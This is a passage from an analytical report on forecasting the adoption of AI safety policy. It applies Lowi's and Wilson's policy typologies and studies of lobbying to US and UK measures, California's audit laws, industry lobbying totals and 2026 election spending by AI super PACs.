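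This is close to a textbook case of client politics. In their benchmark, Le and colleagues score the act as concentrating industrial gains in the United States while causing a net fiscal loss worldwide, once other countries' competing subsidies are counted. Donald Trump urged Congress to scrap the act in March 2025, but Congress left it in place. That August, his administration used grants that had not yet been paid out to help buy a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

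But the act passed because of worries about supply chains and China, and it isn't an AI safety policy. It shows that Congress will spend heavily on companies that make AI chips, which is weak evidence that it would spend heavily on people who study how AI systems fail.

Public computing for researchers is a closer test. The idea is that academics need powerful chips to study advanced models, including their safety, and can't afford them. A federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2023 and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, began a pilot a year later.

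Companies supplied much of what the pilot offers. Le and colleagues record a $30 million commitment from the chipmaker NVIDIA, $24 million of it in computing time, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Six companies made such commitments. This fits the prediction that distributive measures attract organised supporters, since a company that donates computing time also gets researchers used to its products.

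The CREATE AI Act, which would have made the resource permanent, had sponsors from both parties and no obvious opponents, but the 2023–24 Congress did not pass it. The next Congress had not passed it either by the summer of 2026.

Grants for safety research have been easier to start but much smaller. In 2023 the National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on safe AI systems, partly with money from the private funder Open Philanthropy, and awarded $10.9 million in the first round. In May 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million for research on AI's risks to society. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million international fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. None of these programmes needed a new law, because the agencies could act within their existing powers and budgets.

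The chip industry received more than 2,000 times as much as the American programme's $20 million. It was therefore easy for forecasters to answer yes to "Will the government fund AI safety research?", but a yes would have been harder to justify if the question had required $1 billion.

### The record on testing institutes

Britain moved first on testing institutes. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, and that November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute to examine advanced models and research their risks. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. It now focuses on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and ministers said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

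The American institute followed the British one within days. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, after an executive order from President Joe Biden. In March 2024, Congress allowed it up to $10 million. A Senate committee approved a bill to establish the institute in law, but that Congress ended without passing it.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the AI Safety Institute continued to operate. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It remained responsible for testing models for national security risks through voluntary agreements with developers, and was also assigned to oppose foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. In late 2026 Senator Warner was still trying to pass a law giving the standards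 body a leading role in model testing.

Both institutes were created quickly, which fits the argument. Ministers or officials could also easily change their names and tasks without a vote. A forecaster who gave a US testing institute a high chance of adoption in 2023 would have been right, but might have been wrong about what it would be doing two years later.

### How much the type should move a forecast

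These cases broadly support the argument, but governments adopted safety grants, public computing and testing institutes through executive decisions and existing budgets. Supporters also asked Congress for separate laws to make the American computing resource and institute permanent, but they failed. Being distributive or constituent seems to raise the chance that a government will adopt some official version of a measure much more than the chance that a particular bill will pass.

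The cases are also a biased sample, because programmes that exist are easier to find than proposals that nobody took up. A fair test would classify every AI bill by type, including the failures, and compare the success rates. The calculation itself is simple:

chance of passing, given the type = overall chance of passing × (type's share of enacted bills ÷ type's share of introduced bills)

Le and colleagues counted 558 federal AI bills, of which 14, or 2.5%, became law. Suppose that grant programmes made up 10% of the bills and 30% of the laws. A grant bill's chance would then be three times the average, or 7.5%, so more than nine in ten would still fail. The 10% and 30% are invented, but the example shows the likely size of the effect.

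State laws show the risk of relying on a policy's type alone. In MultiState's count for 2025, deepfake laws outnumbered laws with no mandates and laws on the government's own use of AI combined. Deepfake laws are regulatory, since they mostly restrict what people may do, and Lowi's types don't obviously explain why so many passed. Wilson's scheme explains it better, particularly in Cameron's version, because people who make malicious fakes have no trade association to lobby against the laws.

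## Where do forecasts based on policy type go wrong?

Forecasts based on policy type can go wrong at the first step, deciding which type a measure is. In *Developing Public Policy Theory*, Greenberg, Miller and colleagues (1977) tried to test several well-known theories of policymaking, including Lowi's, against dozens of published case studies. They struggled to turn the theories into anything measurable, so they often couldn't tell whether the evidence supported them. The theories fitted the few cases their inventors had picked as illustrations better than they fitted other cases. The researchers called Lowi's theory "not testable" as it stood, because anyone testing it would have to guess so much about what Lowi meant that it would be unclear whose theory they were testing.

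Others who tried to use the scheme had the same trouble. A political scientist who had spent a fair amount of time classifying policies admits in *Comment on Theodore J. Lowi's 'The State in Politics'* to never being able to decide where one type ended and another began. Many of the agencies that interested this writer seemed to administer several types of policy at once.

### Bills that belong to several types

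Greenberg and colleagues give the example of the Chicago Transit Authority, which asked the state of Illinois for a subsidy. A subsidy is distributive, and the state might have settled the matter quietly. But the proposal failed, largely because people began to argue about whose money would pay for it.

AI safety grants could run into the same problem. Suppose Congress paid for a $100 million research programme with a levy on frontier developers. Developers would lobby against the programme as a tax, even though universities would lobby for it as a grant. Larger bills are even harder to classify, and the House's draft SAFE AI Act is too mixed for any single label.

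Kellow (2015), in *From Policy Typologies to Policy Feedback*, thinks "constituent" shouldn't be on Lowi's list, because setting up an agency is different in kind from what the agency then does. An office that hands out research grants and an office that can refuse a developer a licence would both count as constituent, but developers would hardly treat them alike.

The best way to avoid these errors is to classify provisions instead of whole bills, and to classify an agency by its powers. Greenberg and colleagues recommend separating a policy's benefits from its costs, and what it does from how the government pays for it. A forecaster can then look for the provision that opponents would fight hardest, since it may keep the rest from passing.

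Greenberg and colleagues also suggest that Lowi could have replied that people usually agree on which aspect of a policy matters most, because they have seen similar policies before. For example, a law against racial discrimination in hotels shifts access from one group to another, but nearly everyone would treat it as regulation. This defence only works when people do agree, and Wilson pointed out that they have little past experience to go on when a policy is new. That problem would apply to a licence to train an AI model, which is a very new kind of policy.

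### How opponents can change the type

When American politicians proposed Medicare, public health insurance for the elderly, it looked redistributive because workers would pay an extra tax and older people would get the benefits. The American Medical Association tried to recast it as government regulation of doctors. Probably only some people accepted this, and Greenberg and colleagues see no objective way to choose between the two descriptions. In *Typologies of Public Policy*, Steinberger (1980) likewise treats a policy's type as a meaning that people construct during the policy process.

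People could describe a frontier licence in several ways. Its sponsors could call it a national security measure, a small developer could call it a gift to the largest companies, and a business association could say it would put people out of work. Lowi himself noted that people in a controversy often try to define it as redistributive because that draws more people in.

Kellow doesn't think this is a flaw in the theory. Politicians have good reason to present a policy as distributive, since it then offers benefits without provoking much opposition, and a theory of politics ought to allow for such tactics. Policy on the same subject can also change type over decades. Lowi classed the American tariff law of 1930 as distributive and the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 as regulatory, though both were about tariffs.

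This reply is more useful for explaining a past policy fight than for forecasting the next one, because a policy's type, and people's views of that type, often settle only well after the process has begun, as Greenberg and colleagues observe.

They found the same problem in a theory that linked a proposal's chances to the number of people who could block it. In one of their cases, a developer who wanted to put up metal houses in a lower-middle-class neighbourhood seemed to need only two or three approvals. Then the residents organised, which such neighbourhoods rarely did. The developer eventually had to win over the mayor, many of the aldermen, the city's lawyer, the state board of health and the opposition's candidate for mayor, and lost.

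A forecaster can at least quantify the risk that a bill's framing will change. Suppose an incident reporting bill has a 15% chance of passing if it remains a technical matter, and 5% if opponents turn it into a fight about jobs. If the chance of that fight is 30%, the overall forecast is 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 5%, or 12%. All three inputs are guesses, but writing them down shows how much the forecast depends on the framing.

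### Fierce opposition and failure

Lowi's predictions are mostly about the form a conflict takes, such as whether committees keep control of a bill. They could all be true and a forecaster still wouldn't know how many bills pass.

In *The Presidency and Public Policy*, Spitzer (1983) applies the types to presidents and their proposals. He associates distributive and constituent policies with political stability, and regulatory and redistributive policies with conflict. This fits the idea that grants and new offices meet less resistance. However, politics can also be calm because nobody cares enough to pass a bill.

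A forecaster who equated conflict with failure would have been wrong about both the CREATE AI Act and California's SB 53. The CREATE AI Act, on public computing for researchers, stalled in Congress without any obvious opponents, while SB 53 became law despite the veto of its predecessor.

Determined opponents lower a bill's chances on average, so forecasters can reasonably give a contested measure somewhat lower odds. To set a specific number, they have to count bills, including those that failed without a fight.

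### The 2019 expectation about public attention

Based on Lowi's policy types, Perry and Uuk expected the fight over AI safety standards to stay largely out of public view, because regulation seldom interests the public. Their paper is a rare case in which an expectation drawn from these types was recorded years in advance and can be checked.

By November 2026 this looked wrong, given that month's exit poll and the members of Congress publicly promoting licences, shutdown rules and a ban on superintelligence.

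The poll is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covered AI and data centres together, and a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no view on safety standards. Perry and Uuk may also be right about the details, because few voters will follow an argument over which records an auditor can inspect, and a company could win most of what it wants in such arguments. Nobody can score their expectation properly, since they gave neither a date nor a probability.

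Still, the scheme they used probably contributed to the forecasting error. Lowi's regulatory type describes bargaining among well-organised groups. Kellow points out that Lowi has no category for rules that restrain a narrow interest on behalf of the general public, which is what most AI safety rules do. Wilson's category of entrepreneurial politics, in which sponsors rely on publicity, covers such rules. Someone using Wilson's scheme in 2019 would have had more reason to expect a public fight.

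### A reporting duty and a licence

Requiring developers to report large training runs and requiring them to get a licence for those runs are both regulatory policies, but they would cost developers very different amounts. Kellow similarly notes that a modest redistributive policy can cost less than a very large distributive one, so you can't infer the size of the stakes from a policy's type.

Le and colleagues give an idea of how far apart two regulatory measures might be. They had an AI model play politicians, voters, companies, security agencies and research labs, and used it to estimate the chance that a government would adopt each measure under different conditions:

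| Condition | Training licence | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a niche issue | 8% | 18% |
| Just after an attack on the power grid | 82% | 82% |
| High unemployment that people blame on AI | 72% | 72% |
| Shrinking economy, with AI a source of growth | 8% | 72% |
| Run-up to an election | 18% | 62% |

These are a model's answers about imagined situations, and Le and colleagues say they aren't empirical predictions, so it would be a mistake to use them to give a licence an 82% chance after the next grid attack. But they illustrate how two measures of the same type can have very different chances. The licence and the reporting duty are equally likely in two of the conditions, but in another the reporting duty is nine times as likely.

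Actual adoptions also suggest a gap in forecasts based on policy type. California and New York have adopted safety reporting laws, while federal licensing bills were still proposals in late 2026. Forecasters could address this by recording a measure's cost to industry alongside its type, or by using cost instead.

### Eleven measures sorted by salience and cost

Le and colleagues tested the theory that governments adopt measures that address a public worry and cost companies little. They ran a small backtest, which checks a rule against events that have already happened. They scored 11 real AI measures for public salience, based on opinion polls, and rated the cost to industry as low, medium or high.

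| Measure | Salience | Cost | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfake ban or disclosure rule | 0.85 | Low | Yes |
| Ban on non-consensual AI imagery | 0.85 | Low | Yes |
| Ban on AI voices in robocalls | 0.80 | Low | Yes |
| AI anti-discrimination law | 0.55 | Medium | Yes |
| Executive directive on AI safety | 0.50 | Medium | Yes |
| Voluntary company commitments | 0.50 | Low | No |
| Transparency duties for general-purpose AI | 0.50 | High | Yes |
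| Outright ban on facial recognition | 0.53 | High | No |
| Comprehensive federal AI law | 0.50 | High | No |
| Frontier licence with liability | 0.40 | High | No |
| Binding frontier law under a pro-innovation government | 0.40 | High | No |

Governments adopted all three measures that had a salience of at least 0.6 and a low or medium cost. The five high-cost measures all had a salience below 0.6, and four of them failed. The other three measures fall into neither group.

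The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Six of the 11 measures succeeded, so if salience made no difference, there would still be a 12% chance that the three most salient all succeeded (6/11 × 5/10 × 4/9). Those three are also similar, since each restricts fake voices or images.

Salience may not add anything either. A rule without it, which predicts failure for every high-cost measure and success for the rest, gets 9 of the 11 right, compared with 8 for a rule based only on salience with the same cut-off of 0.6.

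A more serious gap for AI safety is that no measure in the table is both salient and expensive. Forecasters most need to know what happens to an expensive measure, such as a licence, once the public is alarmed, and they can't learn that from these 11 cases.

Hindsight can also bias the ratings. A researcher who knows that companies fought a bill and that it died can easily rate its cost as high. The researchers also chose the 11 cases, which don't include two frontier safety laws that passed, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Rating these laws as either high-cost or medium-cost would be defensible. Adding both as high-cost would change that group's record from one success in five to three in seven, while adding both as medium-cost would make the cost rule look better than before.

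Even the last column depends on judgement. The voluntary commitments count as a failure here, apparently because they never became binding, but elsewhere in the paper Le and colleagues give voluntary commitments an 85% chance of adoption.

In a better test, people would use written rules to rate the bills before anyone knew the outcomes, then wait until every bill had passed or failed. The wait could be long because failures are slow to show up. When Le and colleagues looked for bills introduced after January 2025 that were suitable for testing an AI model, they found 19 with known outcomes, and 18 had passed. Predicting that every bill would pass would have been right 95% of the time.

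### Place and period

The transparency duties for general-purpose AI were the only costly measure that succeeded in the backtest. Le and colleagues attribute this to a strong culture of regulation in the place that adopted them. Many other apparent differences between policy types may also reflect the governments involved, because different governments consider different sorts of measures and pass them at different rates.

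Forecasts based on policy type can mislead. In an invented example, legislature A passes 40% of its AI bills and legislature B passes 10%, and the type of bill doesn't affect its chance of passing in either legislature.

| | Grant bills passed | Audit bills passed |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature A | 32 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| Legislature B | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Both together | 34 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

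In the combined figures, grants seem more than twice as likely to pass as audits, but only because most of the grant bills were in the legislature that passes more bills of every kind. Combining two periods in one legislature could produce the same error if grants were proposed more often in the years when AI bills passed easily.

Where a measure is proposed seems to matter a lot. In their main test, Le and colleagues compared how well different methods separated measures that passed from those that failed. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a method gets right, so guessing scores about 0.5. A simple rule based only on jurisdiction scored 0.86, while an AI model given only the bill scored 0.80.

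This wasn't a test of Lowi's types, but a forecaster works out a bill's type from its text. If a model given the whole text does worse than a rule based only on where the bill is, a one-word label taken from that text may not add much. The model improved to 0.89 when it was also given a dated record of events leading up to the bill.

Comparing policy types only within the same legislature and period removes most of the problem, but it leaves very few cases. The 14 federal AI laws, spread over six Congresses and Lowi's four types, average fewer than one per combination of Congress and type. State legislatures pass enough AI bills for a fairer comparison, provided the researcher doesn't combine bills from different states.

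### Easy measures that do little

An accurate forecast can still mislead an advocate who assumes that the measure most likely to be adopted is the best one to pursue. Le and colleagues address this by multiplying each measure's chance of adoption by a score for how well it would work. A ban on AI voices in robocalls gets 0.82 × 0.8, or 0.66. Voluntary commitments are even more likely to be adopted but have no enforcement, so they get 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.17. A frontier licence would work well but probably won't pass, so it gets 0.08 × 0.8, or 0.06.

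These scores are also flawed for anyone worried about catastrophe, because they leave out how much harm each measure could prevent. A robocall ban might work perfectly without reducing the risk of extinction. With harm included, a licence would score higher than the ban if it addressed a little over ten times as much harm, and most people who want a licence think the difference is far larger.

Incident reporting is a less obvious case. Le and colleagues describe a rule that requires developers to report serious incidents but gives the authority no power to act on the reports. A developer could file its report, leave the dangerous system running and still comply with it.

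Some easy measures might speed up AI development. Public computing helps academics study how models fail, but researchers can use the same chips to make models more capable. A law that reserved part of the computing time for safety work would reduce this problem. It would still be distributive, so a forecaster who looked only at policy type would miss the difference.

Supporters of easy measures can reply that a weak law may lead to a stronger one. A few years of incident reports could give an agency the evidence it needs to ask Congress for the power to halt a model. Perry and Uuk's advice on the order in which to pursue policies rests partly on such hopes.

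But Kellow, drawing on the political scientist Murray Edelman, describes how supporters of a public-interest law can lose interest once it passes, while organised groups keep lobbying over how the government carries it out. The law then often reassures people without changing much.

### What classification is still good for

Kevin Smith argued in 2002 that political scientists should keep classifying policies, but by features they can observe and measure rather than by ideal types. For AI bills, those features might include who has to comply, what compliance would cost, who pays, and whether an official can stop a product. Two people can check each of these against the bill's text, although they may still disagree about the cost.

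Two forecasters can test their categories by separately classifying 50 old bills without looking up what happened to them. If they disagree about 20, the labels are too vague to support a forecast. If they agree on nearly all of them, they can then compare each category's success rate within a single legislature.

Without such a comparison, a measure's type is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for setting a probability. A forecaster who classes an audit bill as entrepreneurial knows to find out which developers would pay for the audits, whether they are already lobbying, and which politician is willing to keep the issue in the news. The type alone should move a forecast by a few percentage points at most, while the answers to these questions could reasonably move it from 5% to 15%, or down to 1%.

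## How do companies and other organised groups change the odds?

Organised groups lobby officials, pay for election campaigns and help draft bills, but many of the people a measure affects never organise. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that people who share an interest often fail to act on it because each of them benefits whether or not they help. The temptation to leave the work to others is strongest in large groups, where one person's effort makes almost no difference. Wilson's claim that concentrated costs provoke a fight rests on the same reasoning.

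### Why a few companies can out-organise the public

Take an invented audit bill that has a 20% chance of passing and would cost each of five developers $40 million. One developer could spend $1 million on lobbying and cut the bill's chance to 15%. That saves it 0.05 × $40 million, or $2 million, on average. In general, lobbying against a bill pays when

fall in the bill's chance × the bill's cost to the company > cost of the lobbying.

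Suppose the audits would be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $3 billion and the developers would lose $200 million, so the bill looks well worth passing. But if $1 million of campaigning changes the bill's chance of passing by five percentage points, a citizen who gives $20 changes it by about one in a million, which is worth a thousandth of a cent to that citizen.

Companies also free-ride on each other's lobbying. Once one developer has lobbied, another $1 million from a second developer might only cut the bill's chance of passing from 15% to 13%. That would save the second developer $800,000 on average, which is less than it would spend, so it would do better not to lobby. Trade associations get round this by offering members-only services, such as legal advice, and using the dues to pay for lobbying.

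People do campaign for AI safety, although Olson's argument, taken literally, predicts that hardly anyone will. Some people give for moral reasons, and one rich donor can pay for what millions of people wouldn't. In American AI politics, much of the money on the pro-regulation side comes from wealthy individuals and from Anthropic, which would itself have to follow the rules. Many AI safety bills are therefore likely to have organised campaigns behind them, but those campaigns could shrink quickly if a few donors changed their minds.

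### Why a company might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and usually get rules that benefit them, some of which keep out competitors. He used American states' weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s as evidence. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and stricter where trucks competed more directly with the railways.

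A safety rule could work in a similar way. Suppose it costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, and 4% for one with $500 million. If the smaller company left the market and the larger one gained $50 million a year in profit from its exit, the larger one would be $30 million a year better off after paying the $20 million, so it should support the rule.

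In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, a year after lobbying against the bill. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, thinks the cost of meeting such a requirement could protect OpenAI from newer competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself had warned Governor Newsom in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs but young ones often can't.

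One gap in this argument is that SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up wouldn't have to pay unless California also lowered the threshold. OpenAI had other reasons to ask, including repairing its reputation after the Hugging Face breach a month earlier. Kimura also concedes that the safeguards may be necessary. For a forecaster, OpenAI's motive matters less than whether its support will last once legislators start changing the text.

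### What studies of lobbying have found

Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors published one of the largest studies of Washington lobbying, *Lobbying and Policy Change*, in 2009. They asked lobbyists what they had worked on most recently and followed the resulting 98 issues, many of them obscure, between 1999 and 2002. After four years, policy had not changed on about 60% of the issues, but when it did change, it usually changed a lot.

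The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time, but the side with more high-level government officials behind it won nearly four times in five. Money can still matter, because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, and wealthy interests had already had decades to shape the policies they were defending. In federal AI policy, opponents of a new safety duty win if nothing changes.

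Baumgartner and his co-authors counted policy changes on whole issues, which can come through several bills or an agency's decision, and they looked only at issues that already had lobbyists working on them. Their 40% figure should therefore not be read as a single bill's chance of passing.

For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific policy change, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated how adoption varied with the views of people on middle incomes, people at the 90th income percentile, and 43 powerful interest groups.

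Gilens and Page estimated that a policy change had a 16% chance of adoption when interest groups strongly opposed it and a 47% chance when they strongly favoured it. The chance rose from about 18% to 45% as support among affluent people rose from 20% to 80%. Once Gilens and Page accounted for both groups' views, those of people on middle incomes made almost no difference.

Critics have mostly attacked that last result. Omar Bashir (2015) ran simulations suggesting that the method would badly underestimate any influence average citizens had. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that middle-income and affluent people agreed on about nine in ten of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time. Gilens has replied to such critics that getting what you want because richer people also want it isn't the same as having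 influence.

The result for interest groups has held up better and is more useful here. A rise in the chance of adoption from 16% to 47% multiplies the odds (the chance of adoption divided by the chance of failure) by about 4.7. If the same ratio applied to an AI bill with a 3% chance under strong opposition, strong support would raise its chance to about 13%. This is a rough upper estimate, because groups may also support measures they expect to pass. Gilens and Page's model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

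### Who wants what from AI policy

The companies that build the most advanced models disagree about regulation, and those that support it attach conditions. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory federal rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. He wants the rules to apply only to the few best-resourced laboratories and not to become a way of restricting open models, which anyone can download and run.

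OpenAI also wants one national system. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* says that many provisions of the proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which became the FRONTIER Act, deserve support. In April 2026 the company had backed an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. "OpenAI supports regulation" is therefore too vague to use in a forecast, because the company might support a bill's audit requirement and oppose its liability clause.

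Anthropic was an early supporter of SB 53, though the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* notes that it would have preferred a consistent federal approach. Anthropic has since drafted its own federal bill. In September 2026, leaders of both companies said they supported letting independent watchdogs assess how they develop AI, as KIOS's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* reported.

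Opposition comes from several kinds of business:

- **Investors** hold shares in many young companies and want few rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, are among the largest donors to the campaign for light regulation.
- **Developers of open models** have a particular reason to resist duties to monitor or shut down a model, since they can do neither once other people have copies.
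- **Chipmakers** care most about where they can sell. Lau and colleagues describe how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the Trump administration for months before it agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. After a scandal over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, Nvidia went looking for Democratic lobbyists.
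- **Trade associations** for software and general business mostly object to differing state rules. The tech industry group Chamber of Progress would rather have the federal government do most of the regulating.

Several groups press for stricter AI rules, though often not rules about catastrophic risk. California's union federation sponsored SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Mondaq reports that Governor Newsom signed it over the objections of the California Chamber of Commerce. Family and child-safety groups want limits on chatbots, and one of them, the Institute for Family Studies, opposes a broad federal ban on state AI rules. Some religious figures go further, such as Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI and who signed a public call in 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

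Opponents of data centres may have the widest public support. In November 2026 voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. AI safety organisations share some opponents with all these groups, but a union that has won its rule on dismissals may not push hard for model audits. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, is closer to the safety organisations' position, because it wants mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government power to halt dangerous models.

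### California's audit laws

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Part of the industry supports both laws, and they show how little rules with such support may require.

AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws, and they must meet independence standards, such as not evaluating their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary credential for "independent verification organisations" that show expertise in assessing AI risks. Newsom later ordered officials to open the register in 2027.

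Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* makes clear. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could easily lead someone to resolve a forecasting question incorrectly. SB 813 does give developers a reason to have an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, a court can treat the fact that the company had one as relevant, but not conclusive.

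The April 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against most claims for personal injury or property damage if a private body had certified their model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) names the bill's sponsor as Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of those certifiers. This fits Stigler's argument that industries seek regulation that benefits them. Yet the state Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, as did the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies. A forecaster who considered only who stood to gain would have expected business to support it.

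Legislators then removed the immunity, and the State Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. The philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network (2026) supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed them. It complained that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

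OpenAI endorsed both bills on the day Newsom signed them, after the legislature had passed them. Its endorsement may have reassured the governor, but it came too late to affect the vote in the Assembly. Lehane writes that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills on its list, and reconsidered because of the recent jump in what AI models can do. Companies also have reason to endorse a bill late, because opposing one that will probably pass gains them little. If they often do this, company support will look more powerful in past data than it is. A forecaster should record when each endorsement came, and give more weight to those from before the first committee vote.

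Illinois is a harder test of industry support because its frontier safety law, SB 315, requires independent audits. OpenAI lists SB 315 among the frontier bills it has supported. This suggests that at least one large developer will accept mandatory audits, though it doesn't show that OpenAI would accept a regulator with the power to block its models.

### What lobbying totals reveal

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. That figure comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, which puts the three companies' total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million. The individual amounts in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) add up to only $5.79 million: $2.15 million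 for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods.

Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the year, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

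Anthropic spent about $5.6 million on lobbying in the first nine months of the year and OpenAI about $3.8 million, and both say they want binding federal rules. The director of one AI safety group therefore overstated the case in telling POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation. The totals also cover far more than safety, since Anthropic's filing lists subjects including children's online safety, chip exports and data centres' electricity costs. A forecaster can treat rising spending as decent evidence that companies expect Congress to act, but can't infer from it which way they are pushing on a particular bill.

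### Who won in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The spending figures and election results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

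| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions to a non-profit connected with Public First, on condition that the money is not used for elections. Counts of the spending differ, but *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found $79 million of AI super PAC money across 68 House and Senate seats. That total excludes spending on other contests, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect.

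Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence that its money changed results, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Suppose that 40 of the 48 had a 97% chance of winning anyway and the other eight had a 50% chance. They would win about 43 races even if the network's money had no effect. The crypto industry has used the same approach, which White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls "back the winners". It earns goodwill from people who will soon hold office and makes the group's success rate look better.

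The network's largest expenditure on a contested general election went to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting her, by Stan's figures. But most Republicans in close races whom either network supported also lost, and AI may have had little to do with it. According to *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026), Democrats did a little over four points better nationally than the polls had suggested. A swing of that size can easily outweigh the effect of a few million dollars in advertising.

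The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, an author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, so Leading the Future got the result it wanted despite spending less. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is hard to read as a vote against regulation.

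That race might still have frightened other politicians. A state legislator who saw $8 million of hostile spending might quietly drop a frontier safety bill, and that wouldn't show up in any election result. The race also hurt the network that won. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and another large donor, Ron Conway, said he wouldn't give again. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

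Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee their vote. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main recipients of the network's money, called for federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear voters on AI more than they fear pro-AI spending. He has reason to say so because he works for a progressive advocacy group, but two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

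Public First supported Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, and both will enter the House in January 2027. Nobody can be sure they needed the money, but Congress will have two more members who know how to draft an AI bill and want to pass one. That should raise the number of serious proposals more than it raises any single proposal's chances. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, plans to spend again in 2028. It can be useful to its donors without the support of a majority in Congress, since a few well-placed allies can delay or weaken a bill.

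A better test of the money's effect would start with how members vote on the first contested AI bill of 2027. Researchers could compare members whom a network supported with members of the same party, from similar districts, whom it ignored. They would still have to allow for the fact that networks tend to choose candidates who already agree with them, perhaps by checking what each candidate had said about AI before the money arrived.

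## What lets a measure through or stops it in the United States?

A federal bill has to get past several stages at which a person or body, such as a committee chair, 41 senators or the president, can stop it. Political scientists call these stages veto points. Lobbyists and donors can stop a bill only by persuading someone who has that power.

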